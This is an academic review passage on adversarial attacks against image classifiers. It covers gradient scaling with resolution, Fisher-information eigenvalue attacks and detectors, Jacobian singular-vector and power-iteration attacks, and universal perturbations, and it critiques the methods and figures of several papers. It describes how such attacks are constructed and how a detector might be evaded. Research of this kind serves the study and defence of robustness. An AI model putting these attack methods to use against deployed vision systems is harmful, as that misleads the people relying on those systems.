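A perturbation of fixed length becomes fainter as the number of pixels in the image grows. Whether this makes larger images easier to attack depends on how the gradient changes with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues work this out for ReLU networks at initialisation.

The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is the sum, over all active paths from that pixel to the logit, of the product of the weights along each path. Standard initialisation gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and about half of the ReLU units are active. In a fully connected network with $n$ inputs, the growth in the number of active paths at each layer is cancelled by the weight variance, so the mean squared derivative is $1/n$ whatever the depth or width. A typical gradient entry is therefore about $1/\sqrt n$, so the $\ell_2$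 norm of a logit's gradient stays near 1 at every image size, while its $\ell_1$ norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

Only the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm grows with image size, though people often shorten this result to "gradients grow with image size". The largest singular value does not grow, and for a fixed margin the $\ell_2$ distance stays the same but is spread over more pixels. Going from $32\times32$ to $224\times224$ multiplies $n$ by 49 and divides the change per pixel by 7, which is why the figures given above fall from 2.3 grey levels to a third of a grey level.

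The proof covers convolutional networks but not residual ones, and it assumes random weights, so it does not apply after training. To test whether the result still holds for trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a similarly structured network for each size. After ordinary training, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy did not depend on size. Copying pixels adds no information. If a network first averaged each block of copies, flipping its decision would take the same change per pixel at every size, so the extra vulnerability comes from the network rather than the images.

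Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on image size and, at high strength, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Shrinking real 256×256-pixel photographs, instead of enlarging small ones, gave much the same dependence.

Researchers disagree about why dimension matters. According to Simon-Gabriel et al., Gilmer et al. and Shafahi et al. attribute its effect to the data, arguing that robust classification gets harder for any classifier when images are spread evenly over many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel et al. object that photographs are not spread this way, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, and that higher resolution should therefore help. The results with enlarged images support them, at least for small convolutional networks. But their theory, which describes networks at initialisation, does not fully explain trained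 networks. It predicts that average pooling, which replaces groups of values with their mean, should shrink the gradients. Networks with pooling were more robust, but after training their gradients were about ten times as large as at initialisation.

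## Do inputs with larger eigenvalues need smaller perturbations?

The size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network depends on the margin and on how fast the margin falls as the image changes. The largest eigenvalue of the FIM combines both, since it grows with the gradients of the logits and shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Zhao and colleagues claim that this eigenvalue measures how vulnerable a network is at a given image, and in their test on 800 images, larger eigenvalues were associated with smaller perturbations. But the eigenvalue can also be tiny at an image that is easy to attack, which makes it less reliable as a general robustness score.

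### From KL divergence to an eigenvector

Suppose an attacker wants to change the class probabilities as much as possible with a perturbation $d$ of fixed length. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i(x)\left[\log p_i(x) - \log p_i(x+d)\right].$$

For small $d$, we can expand $\log p_i(x+d)$ to second order. The first-order term is $-d^\top\sum_i p_i\nabla\log p_i$. Since $p_i\nabla\log p_i = \nabla p_i$, and the probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients sum to zero and this term vanishes. The second-order term contains

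$$\sum_i p_i\nabla^2\log p_i = \sum_i\nabla^2p_i - \sum_i p_i(\nabla\log p_i)(\nabla\log p_i)^\top = -F,$$

where the sum of the $\nabla^2p_i$ vanishes for the same reason. What remains is the approximation given earlier,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12 d^\top F d.$$

Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the one along the leading eigenvector of $F$ gives the largest KL divergence, about $\tfrac12\lambda\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue. Zhao and colleagues use this perturbation in their one-step spectral attack. It maximises the change in the probabilities, but an attacker wants to change the decision. Moving probability from one losing class to another raises the KL divergence without changing the decision.

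### How much does the eigenvector gain?

The obvious alternative is to follow the gradient of the loss. Zhao and colleagues searched along each direction for the shortest perturbation that changed the decision. The table shows the mean $\ell_2$ lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and network | Loss gradient | Leading eigenvector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 1.80 | 15% |
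| CIFAR-10, shallow VGG | 1.11 | 1.06 | 5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2% |

The eigenvector method also fooled the networks on slightly more images than the gradient method on MNIST (95.7 against 95.0 per cent) and CIFAR-10 (97.9 against 95.2 per cent). Both methods reached 100 per cent on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues conclude that eigenvectors characterise robustness better than gradients do. The MNIST result gives this some support, but on ImageNet the perturbations differ in size by only 0.01, or less than a hundredth of a grey level per value in a 224×224 colour image.

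A small gain is what one should expect, because the two directions are often almost the same. With two classes they are identical, since the FIM then has only one nonzero eigenvalue and its eigenvector is parallel to the loss gradient. With more classes, let $w_k$ again be the gradient of the margin over class $k$. If the network is confident in class $c$, then

$$\nabla\,\text{loss} = -\sum_{k\ne c}p_kw_k, \qquad F\approx\sum_{k\ne c}p_kw_kw_k^\top.$$

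When one rival is much more likely than the others, its $w_k$ dominates both sums, so the directions differ noticeably only if several rivals matter. For example, two equally likely rivals might each have a margin of 1, with margin gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The leading eigenvector is $(1,0)$, and moving against it changes the decision after a distance of 0.5. The loss gradient mixes the two rivals and points along $(2,1)$, so the attack must move about 0.56, or 12 per cent farther. DeepFool would also find 0.5, because it computes the distance to each boundary separately, but Zhao and colleagues did not include it in this comparison.

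They also state a theorem that their perturbation is optimal. It assumes that $JJ^\top$ is non-singular, where $J$ is here the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities. This assumption never holds, because the rows of $J$ are the gradients of the probabilities and sum to zero, so $JJ^\top$ sends the vector of ones to zero. With two classes, for example, the rows are $g$ and $-g$, and the determinant of $JJ^\top$ is $\|g\|^4-\|g\|^4=0$.

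Dropping one class from the output, since its probability follows from the others, repairs the theorem as long as the remaining gradients are linearly independent. Even then, "optimal" means only that the perturbation has no component along directions that leave the probabilities unchanged to first order. The same is true of the loss gradient, because it is, up to sign, one of the vectors $\nabla\log p_i$ that make up the FIM. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the eigenvector to the gradient.

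The best direction can also change as the image moves. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, follow the leading eigenvector at the original image for part of the allowed length, recompute the FIM at the new point, and follow the leading eigenvector there for the rest. Their toy example is a network trained on XOR, where opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. Near the middle of the square, a straight step can carry a point past the other class and into the opposite corner, which has the same label as the starting point. Recomputing the direction helped most in this region, by almost one percentage point at best, compared with about half a point over the whole square.

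On MNIST, the two-step attack fooled a small convolutional network more often than the one-step attack. The difference was small for short perturbations and much larger for intermediate ones. Tron and colleagues conclude that the local approximations no longer make sense for the longest perturbations. They attribute the two-step attack's advantage to the curvature of the geometry that the FIM defines. That may be right, but they compared the two-step attack only with the one-step spectral attack, and gradient attacks also improve when they recompute their direction.

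Zhao and colleagues used perturbations computed on one MNIST network to attack another. Perturbations from ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained ones 23 per cent of the time on average, while perturbations from adversarially trained networks fooled ordinary ones 81 per cent. Zhao and colleagues do not settle on a reason for the difference, and the training may not account for all of it, because the adversarially trained networks also had a different activation function.

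### The 800-image scatter

In their main test, Zhao and colleagues took 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they computed the largest eigenvalue and searched lengths from 0 to 6 for the smallest perturbation that changed the decision. That smallest length fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. They call the correlation obvious but give no coefficient. They searched only one direction per image, so each length is an upper limit on the true minimum.

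A straight line is not what the KL argument predicts. Suppose the decision changes once the KL divergence reaches a fixed value $k$. Setting $\tfrac12\lambda r^2=k$ gives

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda}},$$

so a hundredfold increase in the eigenvalue should divide the least length by 10. If the length is 5 at an eigenvalue of 0.01, it should be 0.5 at an eigenvalue of 1 and 0.05 at an eigenvalue of 100. Against the logarithm of the eigenvalue, this is a steep curve that flattens out.

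Differences in margin explain the straight line better. With two classes, $\lambda=p(1-p)s^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class and $s$ is the norm of the margin's gradient. For a confident prediction with margin $m$, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so $\log\lambda\approx2\log s-m$. Zhang and colleagues derive the same approximation for a network with many classes and one main rival. Since the linear distance to the boundary is $m/s$, it follows that

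$$r\approx\frac{2\log s-\log\lambda}{s}.$$

If the gradient norm is similar at every image, the least length falls in a straight line as $\log\lambda$ rises. With $s=2$, for instance:

| Margin | Linear distance | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.0099 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0013 |

The network is equally sensitive in all four rows. The eigenvalue predicts the distance only because it reflects the margin, which can be computed from the logits without any derivatives. The 800 images may behave similarly. A plot of the least perturbation against the margin alone would show how much the eigenvalue adds to the prediction, but Zhao and colleagues don't give one.

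### Confident predictions

When gradients also differ between images, the eigenvalue can be misleading. Suppose there are two images, each with two possible classes. The first has a margin of 10 and a gradient norm of 5, and the second has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 1. Both are at a linear distance of 2 from the boundary, but their eigenvalues are about 0.0011 and 0.105. The eigenvalues make the first image look about 90 times less sensitive, although perturbations of the same length change both decisions.

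An image with a smaller eigenvalue can even need a smaller perturbation. If the first image's gradient norm were 10, its distance to the boundary would be 1, half that of the second image, but its eigenvalue would be 0.0045, about 23 times smaller than the second's.

The error comes from the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. At the boundary, the two classes are equally likely. For the first image, with gradient norm 5, the true KL divergence between the starting probabilities and these equal ones is 0.69, but $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$ gives 0.0023, about 300 times too small. For the second image, the true divergence is 0.33 and the approximation gives 0.21. The FIM describes only the flat part of softmax at the starting image, but the probabilities change abruptly closer to the boundary.

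Zhang and colleagues tested the approximation on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found an average error of less than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, which they consider negligible. But the error should be compared with the KL divergence itself. In the example, $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$ and the true value are both small until the image gets near the boundary, so a small error there is little evidence that the approximation holds until the decision changes.

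The two images differ only in the scale of their logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 5 turns the second case into the first, which changes no decisions but divides the eigenvalue by more than 90. Longer training can have a similar effect, because larger margins keep lowering the loss even after the network classifies an image correctly.

This suggests another explanation for why the average trace of the FIM (the sum of its eigenvalues) fell towards the end of training on MNIST in *Model-centric Data Manifold*. The paper's explanation is that small changes to the image should not influence a fully trained network, so the gradient of every class's log-probability should be almost zero. But for the first image above, the gradient of the losing class's log-probability still has a norm of about 5, and the trace is small only because that class has a probability of about 0.00005. A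 falling trace is therefore weak evidence that a network has become harder to attack.

Comparing directions at a single image avoids some of these problems, since every direction starts from the same probabilities. In another MNIST experiment, *Model-centric Data Manifold* repeatedly moved an image in directions with eigenvalue zero, recomputing the FIM at each step. The digit became almost indistinguishable from noise, but even that far from the original image, the network continued to give the original class a high probability, as the spectrum predicted.

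Among directions with nonzero eigenvalues, though, the leading eigenvector can still miss the nearest boundary when the network is confident. Suppose one rival class has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 1, while another has a margin of 8 and a gradient norm of 8, and the two gradients are perpendicular. Their boundaries are at distances 2 and 1. The second class has such a low probability that its direction has an eigenvalue of only about 0.02, compared with 0.105 for the first, so the leading eigenvector points to the farther boundary.

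### Detecting adversarial images

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that adversarial images tend to have larger eigenvalues than the originals. On the MNIST test set, the two distributions differed in magnitude but overlapped. Softmax can explain much of this increase. When the first image in the earlier example moves to the boundary, $p(1-p)$ rises to a quarter, which raises the eigenvalue from 0.0011 to 6.25 even though the gradient of the margin stays the same.

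They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise adversarial images from the 20 largest eigenvalues. The normal examples included images with random noise, so the detector wouldn't mistake harmless noise for an attack. But both datasets have ten classes, so at most nine of the 20 eigenvalues can be nonzero, and the rest are only numerical error.

The table gives the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 50 per cent is no better than chance. The baseline combines two earlier measures: how close an image's internal features are to those of the training images, and how uncertain the network's prediction is.

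| Attack | MNIST, baseline | MNIST, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 82.4% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 80.2% |
| One-step, chosen target class | 95.8% | 98.5% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Optimisation-based | 95.4% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 98.8% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Spectral attack | 86.0% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 98.0% |

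The eigenvalue detector outperformed the combined baseline in nine of the ten comparisons, although it was still fairly weak against the fast gradient method on CIFAR-10. It generalised well when Zhao and colleagues trained it on one kind of attack on MNIST and tested it on another, with an AUC between 89 and 99 per cent. It generalised worst when trained on the spectral attack, perhaps because that attack's perturbations are less varied.

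None of these attacks tried to avoid the detector, so the scores provide little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows it is there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini and Wagner bypassed earlier detectors, including both baselines, by modifying the attack's objective, but they report no such test of their own detector.

Based on the saturation formula, an attacker might adapt by pushing images further past the boundary. In the two-class example, pushing the first image another 2 units past the boundary would make the network as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. The eigenvalue would return to 0.0011, but the perturbation would be twice as long. This may not work as easily on a real network, because its gradients change along the way and the detector uses several eigenvalues. The detector did well against attacks with repeated steps,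 which can also end in confident mistakes, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how confident the network was in those images.

### The largest eigenvalue as a robustness score

If the largest eigenvalue measures a network's vulnerability at one image, its average over images might measure the vulnerability of the whole network. Zhang and colleagues propose this average as a robustness score that can be computed without running an attack, with lower values expected for more robust networks. They also propose a version that averages the eigenvalue's reciprocal, so that higher values should mean more robustness. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, had already tried to lower the eigenvalue through training.

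Zhang and colleagues computed the scores from samples of 500 images. Their datasets included MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and chest X-rays. The table shows four networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial images from the CW attack, which uses optimisation to find short perturbations. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images whose classification the attack changes. The PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels.

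| Network | Average eigenvalue | Average reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

Ranking the networks by average reciprocal gives the same order as the CW attack, while ranking them by average eigenvalue swaps ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, a transformer. ViT-B-16 was the easiest network to attack with PGD, though its average eigenvalue is the second lowest. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against a different attack. But a score presented as independent of any attack should be reasonably accurate even for an attack that wasn't used in training.

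VGG16's average reciprocal also looks like an effect of saturation. It is nearly 9,000 times the reciprocal of the average eigenvalue, which is about 11. A gap this large arises when some images have extremely small eigenvalues, as happens when predictions are very confident. The paper reports the same problem on MNIST, where ResNet18 had an average reciprocal of about 24,500, and attributes the small eigenvalues partly to the network's certainty. It then leaves MNIST out of its comparison of datasets.

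The two versions of the score give opposite results for the X-rays. ResNet18's average eigenvalue was 5.95 on the X-rays, 1.11 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the X-rays are the most vulnerable dataset. The average reciprocals were 36.3, 1.4 and 5.7 respectively, which suggests that they are the most robust. The CW attack's success rates fit the reciprocals, at 37 per cent on the X-rays, 95 per cent on ImageNet and 62 per cent on CIFAR-100.

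Adversarial training gave a similarly mixed result. Training ResNet18 against the CW attack lowered the average eigenvalue by 66 per cent and CW's success by 68 per cent. But PGD's success fell by only 13 per cent, and PGD still changed the network's decision on 87 per cent of the images.

Zhang and colleagues also use theory to rank architectures from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18, ViT-B-16. They describe the experiments as largely consistent with this ranking, but VGG16 is the most robust network by every measure in the table. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 measurements, the average reciprocals were 11.4 for ViT-B-16, 9.6 for ResNet18, 1.4 for DenseNet121 and 1.0 for VGG16. This matches the theoretical order except that VGG16 ranks below DenseNet121.

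The theory doesn't determine how the networks rank in robustness either. It bounds the largest singular value of the Jacobian by a product of terms that depend on the norms of the layers' weights. If every weight matrix had norm 1, the bounds would be 1 for VGG16, about 2,000 for ResNet18, $10^8$ for ViT-B-16 and $10^{17}$ for DenseNet121, and VGG16 would rank as the most robust. Real weight matrices don't all have norm 1, so the ranking depends on the weights' values as well as on the architecture.

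The score is hard to estimate without access to gradients. Zhang and colleagues try random directions, estimate the sensitivity along each from the network's outputs, and keep the largest value. This underestimates the score because, in an image with many thousands of pixel values, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the leading eigenvector. For ResNet18, the method gave 0.0056 on the X-rays and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.95 and 0.73 from gradients, which are about 1,000 and 200 times larger. Both methods ranked the two datasets in the same order, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the estimates are consistent.

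Zhang and colleagues report correlations only between the reciprocal of the eigenvalue and a measure based on the norm of the network's gradient at the same images. These range from 0.80 to 0.95, which is unsurprising because both quantities come from the same derivatives. They do not correlate the eigenvalue with the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and they present their score as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks, not in place of them.

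## Why are some directions stronger than others?

If all ten singular values of a CIFAR-10 classifier's Jacobian equal 10, the root-mean-square gain in a random unit direction is only about 0.57. Random noise therefore has to be about 17.5 times as long as the best perturbation to move the logits equally far. An uneven spectrum widens this gap. With one singular value of 10 and nine of 1, the gain in a random direction drops to 0.19, and the noise has to be 53 times as long.

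Most of the gap comes from the small number of classes. With $K$ classes, at most $K$ independent directions have any gain, and at most $K-1$ affect the decision, because the decision depends only on differences between logits. Any part of a perturbation outside this subspace makes it larger without affecting the decision.

A direction becomes very strong when each layer passes its amplified signal to a direction that the next layer also amplifies. Suppose a network's first layer stretches the direction $(1,0)$ by 10 and leaves $(0,1)$ alone. If the second layer does the same, the gain along $(1,0)$ is 100. If the second layer instead stretches $(0,1)$ by 10 and leaves $(1,0)$ alone, both directions have a gain of only 10.

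### A large gain is not enough

For each right singular vector $v_i$, the Jacobian gives $Jv_i=\sigma_iu_i$, where $u_i$ is a vector of length 1 with one entry per class. These $u_i$ are the left singular vectors, and they show how a step along $v_i$ distributes its effect among the logits. If the network predicts class $c$, a small step along $v_i$ changes the margin over class $k$ at the rate

$$\sigma_i\,(u_{i,c}-u_{i,k}).$$

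When the two entries are equal, the margin doesn't change, however large $\sigma_i$ is.

For example, suppose a network predicts "cat" with a margin of 1 over "fox" and 20 over "lorry". Its largest singular value is 10, with $u_1=(1,1,-2)/\sqrt6$, and its second largest is 4, with $u_2=(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$. A step along $v_1$ changes the cat and fox logits equally, so it can change the decision only to "lorry", at a distance of 1.63. A step against $v_2$ lowers the cat logit and raises the fox logit, which changes the decision at a distance of 0.18, about a ninth as far, even though $v_2$ is the weaker direction. Something similar may happen in segmentation networks, where Shibata and colleagues found that perturbations along lower-ranked eigenvectors did more damage than those along the leading one.

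### An iterative attack as power iteration

Roth and colleagues show that a repeated gradient attack can act as power iteration, the alternating multiplication by $J$ and $J^\top$ that finds $v_1$. Their attack limits the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation to $\epsilon$ and tries to maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, $\|f(x+d)-f(x)\|_2$. It starts from a random small perturbation and repeats three operations:

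1. A forward pass computes the change in the logits so far, $f(x+d)-f(x)$.
2. A backward pass multiplies this change by $J^\top$, which gives the input direction that increases it fastest.
3. The attack takes a step of weight $\alpha$ in that direction and pulls the result back within the limit.

The match with power iteration requires two conditions. First, every perturbation within the limit must keep the input in the same linear region of the ReLU network, so that the change in the logits is exactly $Jd$ and the backward pass gives $J^\top Jd$. Second, $\alpha$ must tend to infinity, so that the old perturbation becomes negligible compared with the new step. The pull-back then gives a new $d$ of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of $J^\top Jd$, which is the result of one round of power iteration.

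The theorem is about training. Adversarial training of this kind adds to the ordinary loss a multiple $\lambda$ of the largest logit change that an attack can cause. Within one linear region, the largest change for a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon\sigma_1$, so the training minimises

$$\text{ordinary loss}+\lambda\,\epsilon\,\sigma_1(J(x)),$$

averaged over the training images. In other words, it penalises the largest singular value at each image. The theorem also covers other norms. If the attack limits the $\ell_p$ norm of the perturbation and measures the logit change in the $\ell_q$ norm, with $p$ and $q$ each equal to 1, 2 or $\infty$, the penalty becomes the $(p,q)$-operator norm, the largest value of $\|Jv\|_q$ over all $v$ with $\|v\|_p=1$. For some pairs, computing this maximum is NP-hard. There the theorem equates two iterative procedures, and neither comes with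 a guarantee of finding the true maximum.

The number of steps an attack needs depends on how close the two largest singular values are. Each step multiplies the ratio of the component along $v_2$ to the component along $v_1$ by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. If the singular values are 10 and 5, one step reduces this ratio to a quarter of its initial value, whereas if they are 10 and 9, ten steps reduce it to about 12 per cent. Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training on one-step attacks protects poorly against multi-step attacks, because one step usually gives a poor approximation to the leading singular vector.

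I would not apply that explanation to ordinary attacks, because they use a different loss. They usually use cross-entropy, as Roth and colleagues do in their own tests. With cross-entropy, the forward pass gives the class probabilities minus the correct label (a vector with a 1 for the correct class), not $Jd$. In a single linear region with two classes, every step points along the margin gradient, so the steps do not converge to $v_1$. Curvature, which makes the gradient turn as the image changes, better explains why repeated steps help so much.

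An attacker may benefit from failing to converge to $v_1$. In the cat and fox example, power iteration would converge to the direction that needs a perturbation of length 1.63. The leading singular vector is optimal only for moving the logits as far as possible, although Roth and colleagues conclude that it determines the optimal adversarial perturbation.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Besides ordinary and adversarial training, they tried two spectral penalties. The local penalty applies to the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training image. The global penalty applies to the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, which does not depend on the image. They chose the penalty strengths so that accuracy on clean images would roughly match that of adversarial training. An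 earlier version of the paper reports the clean accuracies.

| Training | Seven-layer network | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Local penalty | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Global penalty | 80.4% | not reported |

Roth and colleagues report robust accuracy only as curves, without exact numbers. Over a range of perturbation sizes, the local penalty and adversarial training give equal robustness, well above that of the ordinary network, while the global penalty hardly helps. Networks can also be trained on mixtures of the local penalty and adversarial training, trading one for the other smoothly. These results fit the theorem well, though two equally robust networks can still differ. The global penalty's failure also makes sense, because it limits the product of the layers' largest gains rather than the network's true largest gain. In the two-layer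 example above, that product is 100 in both versions, even though the true largest gain is only 10 in one of them.

They then computed full spectra of the Jacobian of the penultimate features, rather than of the logits, at 200 test images and at adversarial versions of the same images. The final weight matrix $W$ turns these features into logits, so the logit Jacobian is $W$ times the feature Jacobian. A direction that changes the features strongly may therefore have no effect on the logits if $W$ maps that change to zero.

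Adversarial training and the local penalty made the singular values much smaller, but the global penalty barely changed them. A smaller feature spectrum is weak evidence of robustness on its own, since larger entries in $W$ could offset it. The robust accuracies are better evidence because they don't depend on scale.

For all four training methods, the adversarial perturbations aligned most closely with the Jacobian's leading singular vectors and progressively less with lower-ranked ones. Their alignment with a random network's singular vectors was about the same at every rank. Longer perturbations aligned less closely with the leading vector, as expected if the Jacobian changes along the perturbation.

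Some of this alignment is automatic. Backpropagation multiplies some vector $a$ in feature space by $J^\top$, which gives

$$J^\top a=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i^\top a)\,v_i.$$

The gradient's component along each $v_i$ includes a factor of $\sigma_i$, so the gradient is weighted towards the leading singular vectors for almost any $a$. For example, if the singular values are 10 and 1 and $a$ has equal components along $u_1$ and $u_2$, the gradient has a cosine of 0.995 with $v_1$ and 0.10 with $v_2$. The alignment confirms that successful attacks use directions of high gain, but a gradient attack on any network with an uneven spectrum would show a similar pattern. The alignment therefore doesn't establish that the smallest perturbation that changes the decision lies along $v_1$.

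Roth and colleagues tested how well the theorem's first condition holds in practice by moving images in random and adversarial directions and measuring how much the features departed from the linear prediction. For networks with adversarial training or the local penalty, the error was negligible up to the perturbation size used in training, and beyond that it grew roughly in proportion to distance. The ordinary network was much less linear, and its largest singular value rose steeply near the image.

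They also counted the ReLU units that kept their state under added noise. Both adversarial training and the local penalty made more units keep their state around test images, which means the linear regions there were larger. Neither had any effect around random points that did not resemble images. The theorem's approximation is therefore good for networks trained in these ways and poor for ordinary ones, which limits its use in explaining why ordinary networks are so easy to attack.

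### Directions that many images share

Each image has its own Jacobian and its own strong directions. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that each make a network misclassify a large share of images. For one pattern to work on so many images, their strong directions must overlap.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, search for directions that are strong across many images. They compute the Jacobian of a hidden layer at each image in a batch and stack these matrices vertically. The squared gain of the stacked matrix along a direction is the sum of the squared gains at the individual images. Suppose the Jacobians at two images have the same three right singular vectors, with gains of 5, 0 and 4 at one image and 0, 5 and 4 at the other. The sums of squares are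 25, 25 and 32, so the leading singular vector of the stack is the third direction, although it is not the strongest direction for either image.

Universal perturbations usually have a limit per pixel, so Khrulkov and Oseledets replace the ordinary singular vector with a $(p,q)$-singular vector, the $v$ that maximises $\|Jv\|_q$ subject to $\|v\|_p=1$. They set $p=\infty$. Ideally they would also set $q=\infty$, which counts only the single largest change in the layer, but they use $q=10$ because it is smoother to optimise. One round of the generalised power method is then

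$$v\leftarrow\mathrm{sign}\!\left(J^\top\psi(Jv)\right),\qquad \psi(y)=\mathrm{sign}(y)\,|y|^{q-1}.$$

The function $\psi$ raises each unit's response to the ninth power, so the strongest responses dominate. The outer sign moves every pixel value up or down by the maximum allowed amount. For 64 images and an early layer of the image classifier VGG-19, the stacked matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, but the method needs only the matrix's products with vectors.

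Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 photographs to compute patterns that changed each pixel value by 10 levels out of 255, then tested them on 50,000 photographs. The best pattern's fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class it changed, was 60 per cent for VGG-19, 52 per cent for VGG-16 and 44 per cent for ResNet50. With only 16 images, the method still reached 56 per cent on VGG-19. The earlier method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only about 20 per cent on that network with 128 images, and their own results show that it needs about 3,000 to reach 60 per cent. Since so few images suffice, the overlap must be large.

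A larger singular value did not reliably mean a higher fooling rate, as the results for four layers show.

| Layer | VGG-16, singular value | VGG-16, fooling rate | VGG-19, singular value | VGG-19, fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

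In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value gave the best perturbation. One reason is that the singular value measures how much a hidden layer changes, and later layers may amplify or suppress that change. Another is that different layers work on different scales.

Khrulkov and Oseledets report that singular values are generally largest in VGG-19, smaller in VGG-16 and much smaller in ResNet50, which is also the order of the networks' best fooling rates. But at each of the four layers in their table, VGG-16's singular value is 1.5 to 2 times VGG-19's, even though its maximum fooling rate is lower. So their suggestion that the singular value could measure a network's robustness needs better evidence.

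Many of the shared directions are patterns that resemble fields of edges, and they are very similar to images that other researchers had made to activate the edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbations work by filling the picture with false edges. The transfer results support this. The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60 per cent of the images and ResNet50 on 47 per cent, more than the patterns made from those networks did. If most image classifiers begin by detecting edges, a pattern that disrupts edge detection in one should disrupt it in others. Khrulkov and Oseledets did not test an edge pattern of the same strength made without any network, which would be a natural control.

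Architecture also shapes the patterns, so edges are only part of the explanation. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) modified the method to alter only 5 per cent of the pixels. After each round, they kept the largest entries of the perturbation and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as the rounds proceeded. On ViT, a transformer that cuts each image into square patches, the altered pixels formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between patches. On EfficientNets, the pattern looked more like white noise.

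When each pattern was computed from 256 images, the sparse attack reached fooling rates of 95 per cent on ResNet152, 53 per cent on ViT and 15 per cent on EfficientNet-B3. The dense attack reached 36, 26 and 13 per cent. Kuvshinova and colleagues call their sparse attack significantly superior, but the comparison is uneven because the sparse attack could change a pixel value by the whole range from black to white, while the dense one could change it by only 10 levels out of 255. If every selected pixel changes by the maximum allowed, the sparse perturbation is about 5.7 times as large as the dense one in the $\ell_2$ norm.

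Khrulkov and Oseledets found that higher values of $q$, up to about 5, worked better on VGG-19, but Kuvshinova and colleagues found that lower values worked better on most of the networks they tested. For the sparse attack, $q=1$ was best on all nine networks. In both papers, perturbations computed from early layers tended to be the most effective.

### When does a shared direction fool many images?

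*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) gives conditions under which an attack confined to a few fixed directions must succeed. The classifier has two classes and a single output $f$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. At an image $x$ in the positive class, the linear distance to the boundary is $f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. Let $\eta$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1, and suppose the attacker can move only within a subspace $V$. The best available direction is the part of $\eta$ that lies in $V$. If this part has length $\alpha$, the slope is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the linear distance is divided by $\alpha$. When $\alpha=0.25$, an image at linear distance 0.5 needs a perturbation of length 2.

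The formal result allows for images that do not fit. Suppose that the part of $\eta$ in $V$ has length at least $\alpha$ for all but a share $\delta$ of the images, and that the gradient has norm at least $\beta$ for all but a share $\gamma$. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then, for any length $\epsilon$ up to $\alpha\beta/L$,

$$\text{fooling rate}\;\ge\;\Pr\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\le\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\right)-\delta-\gamma.$$

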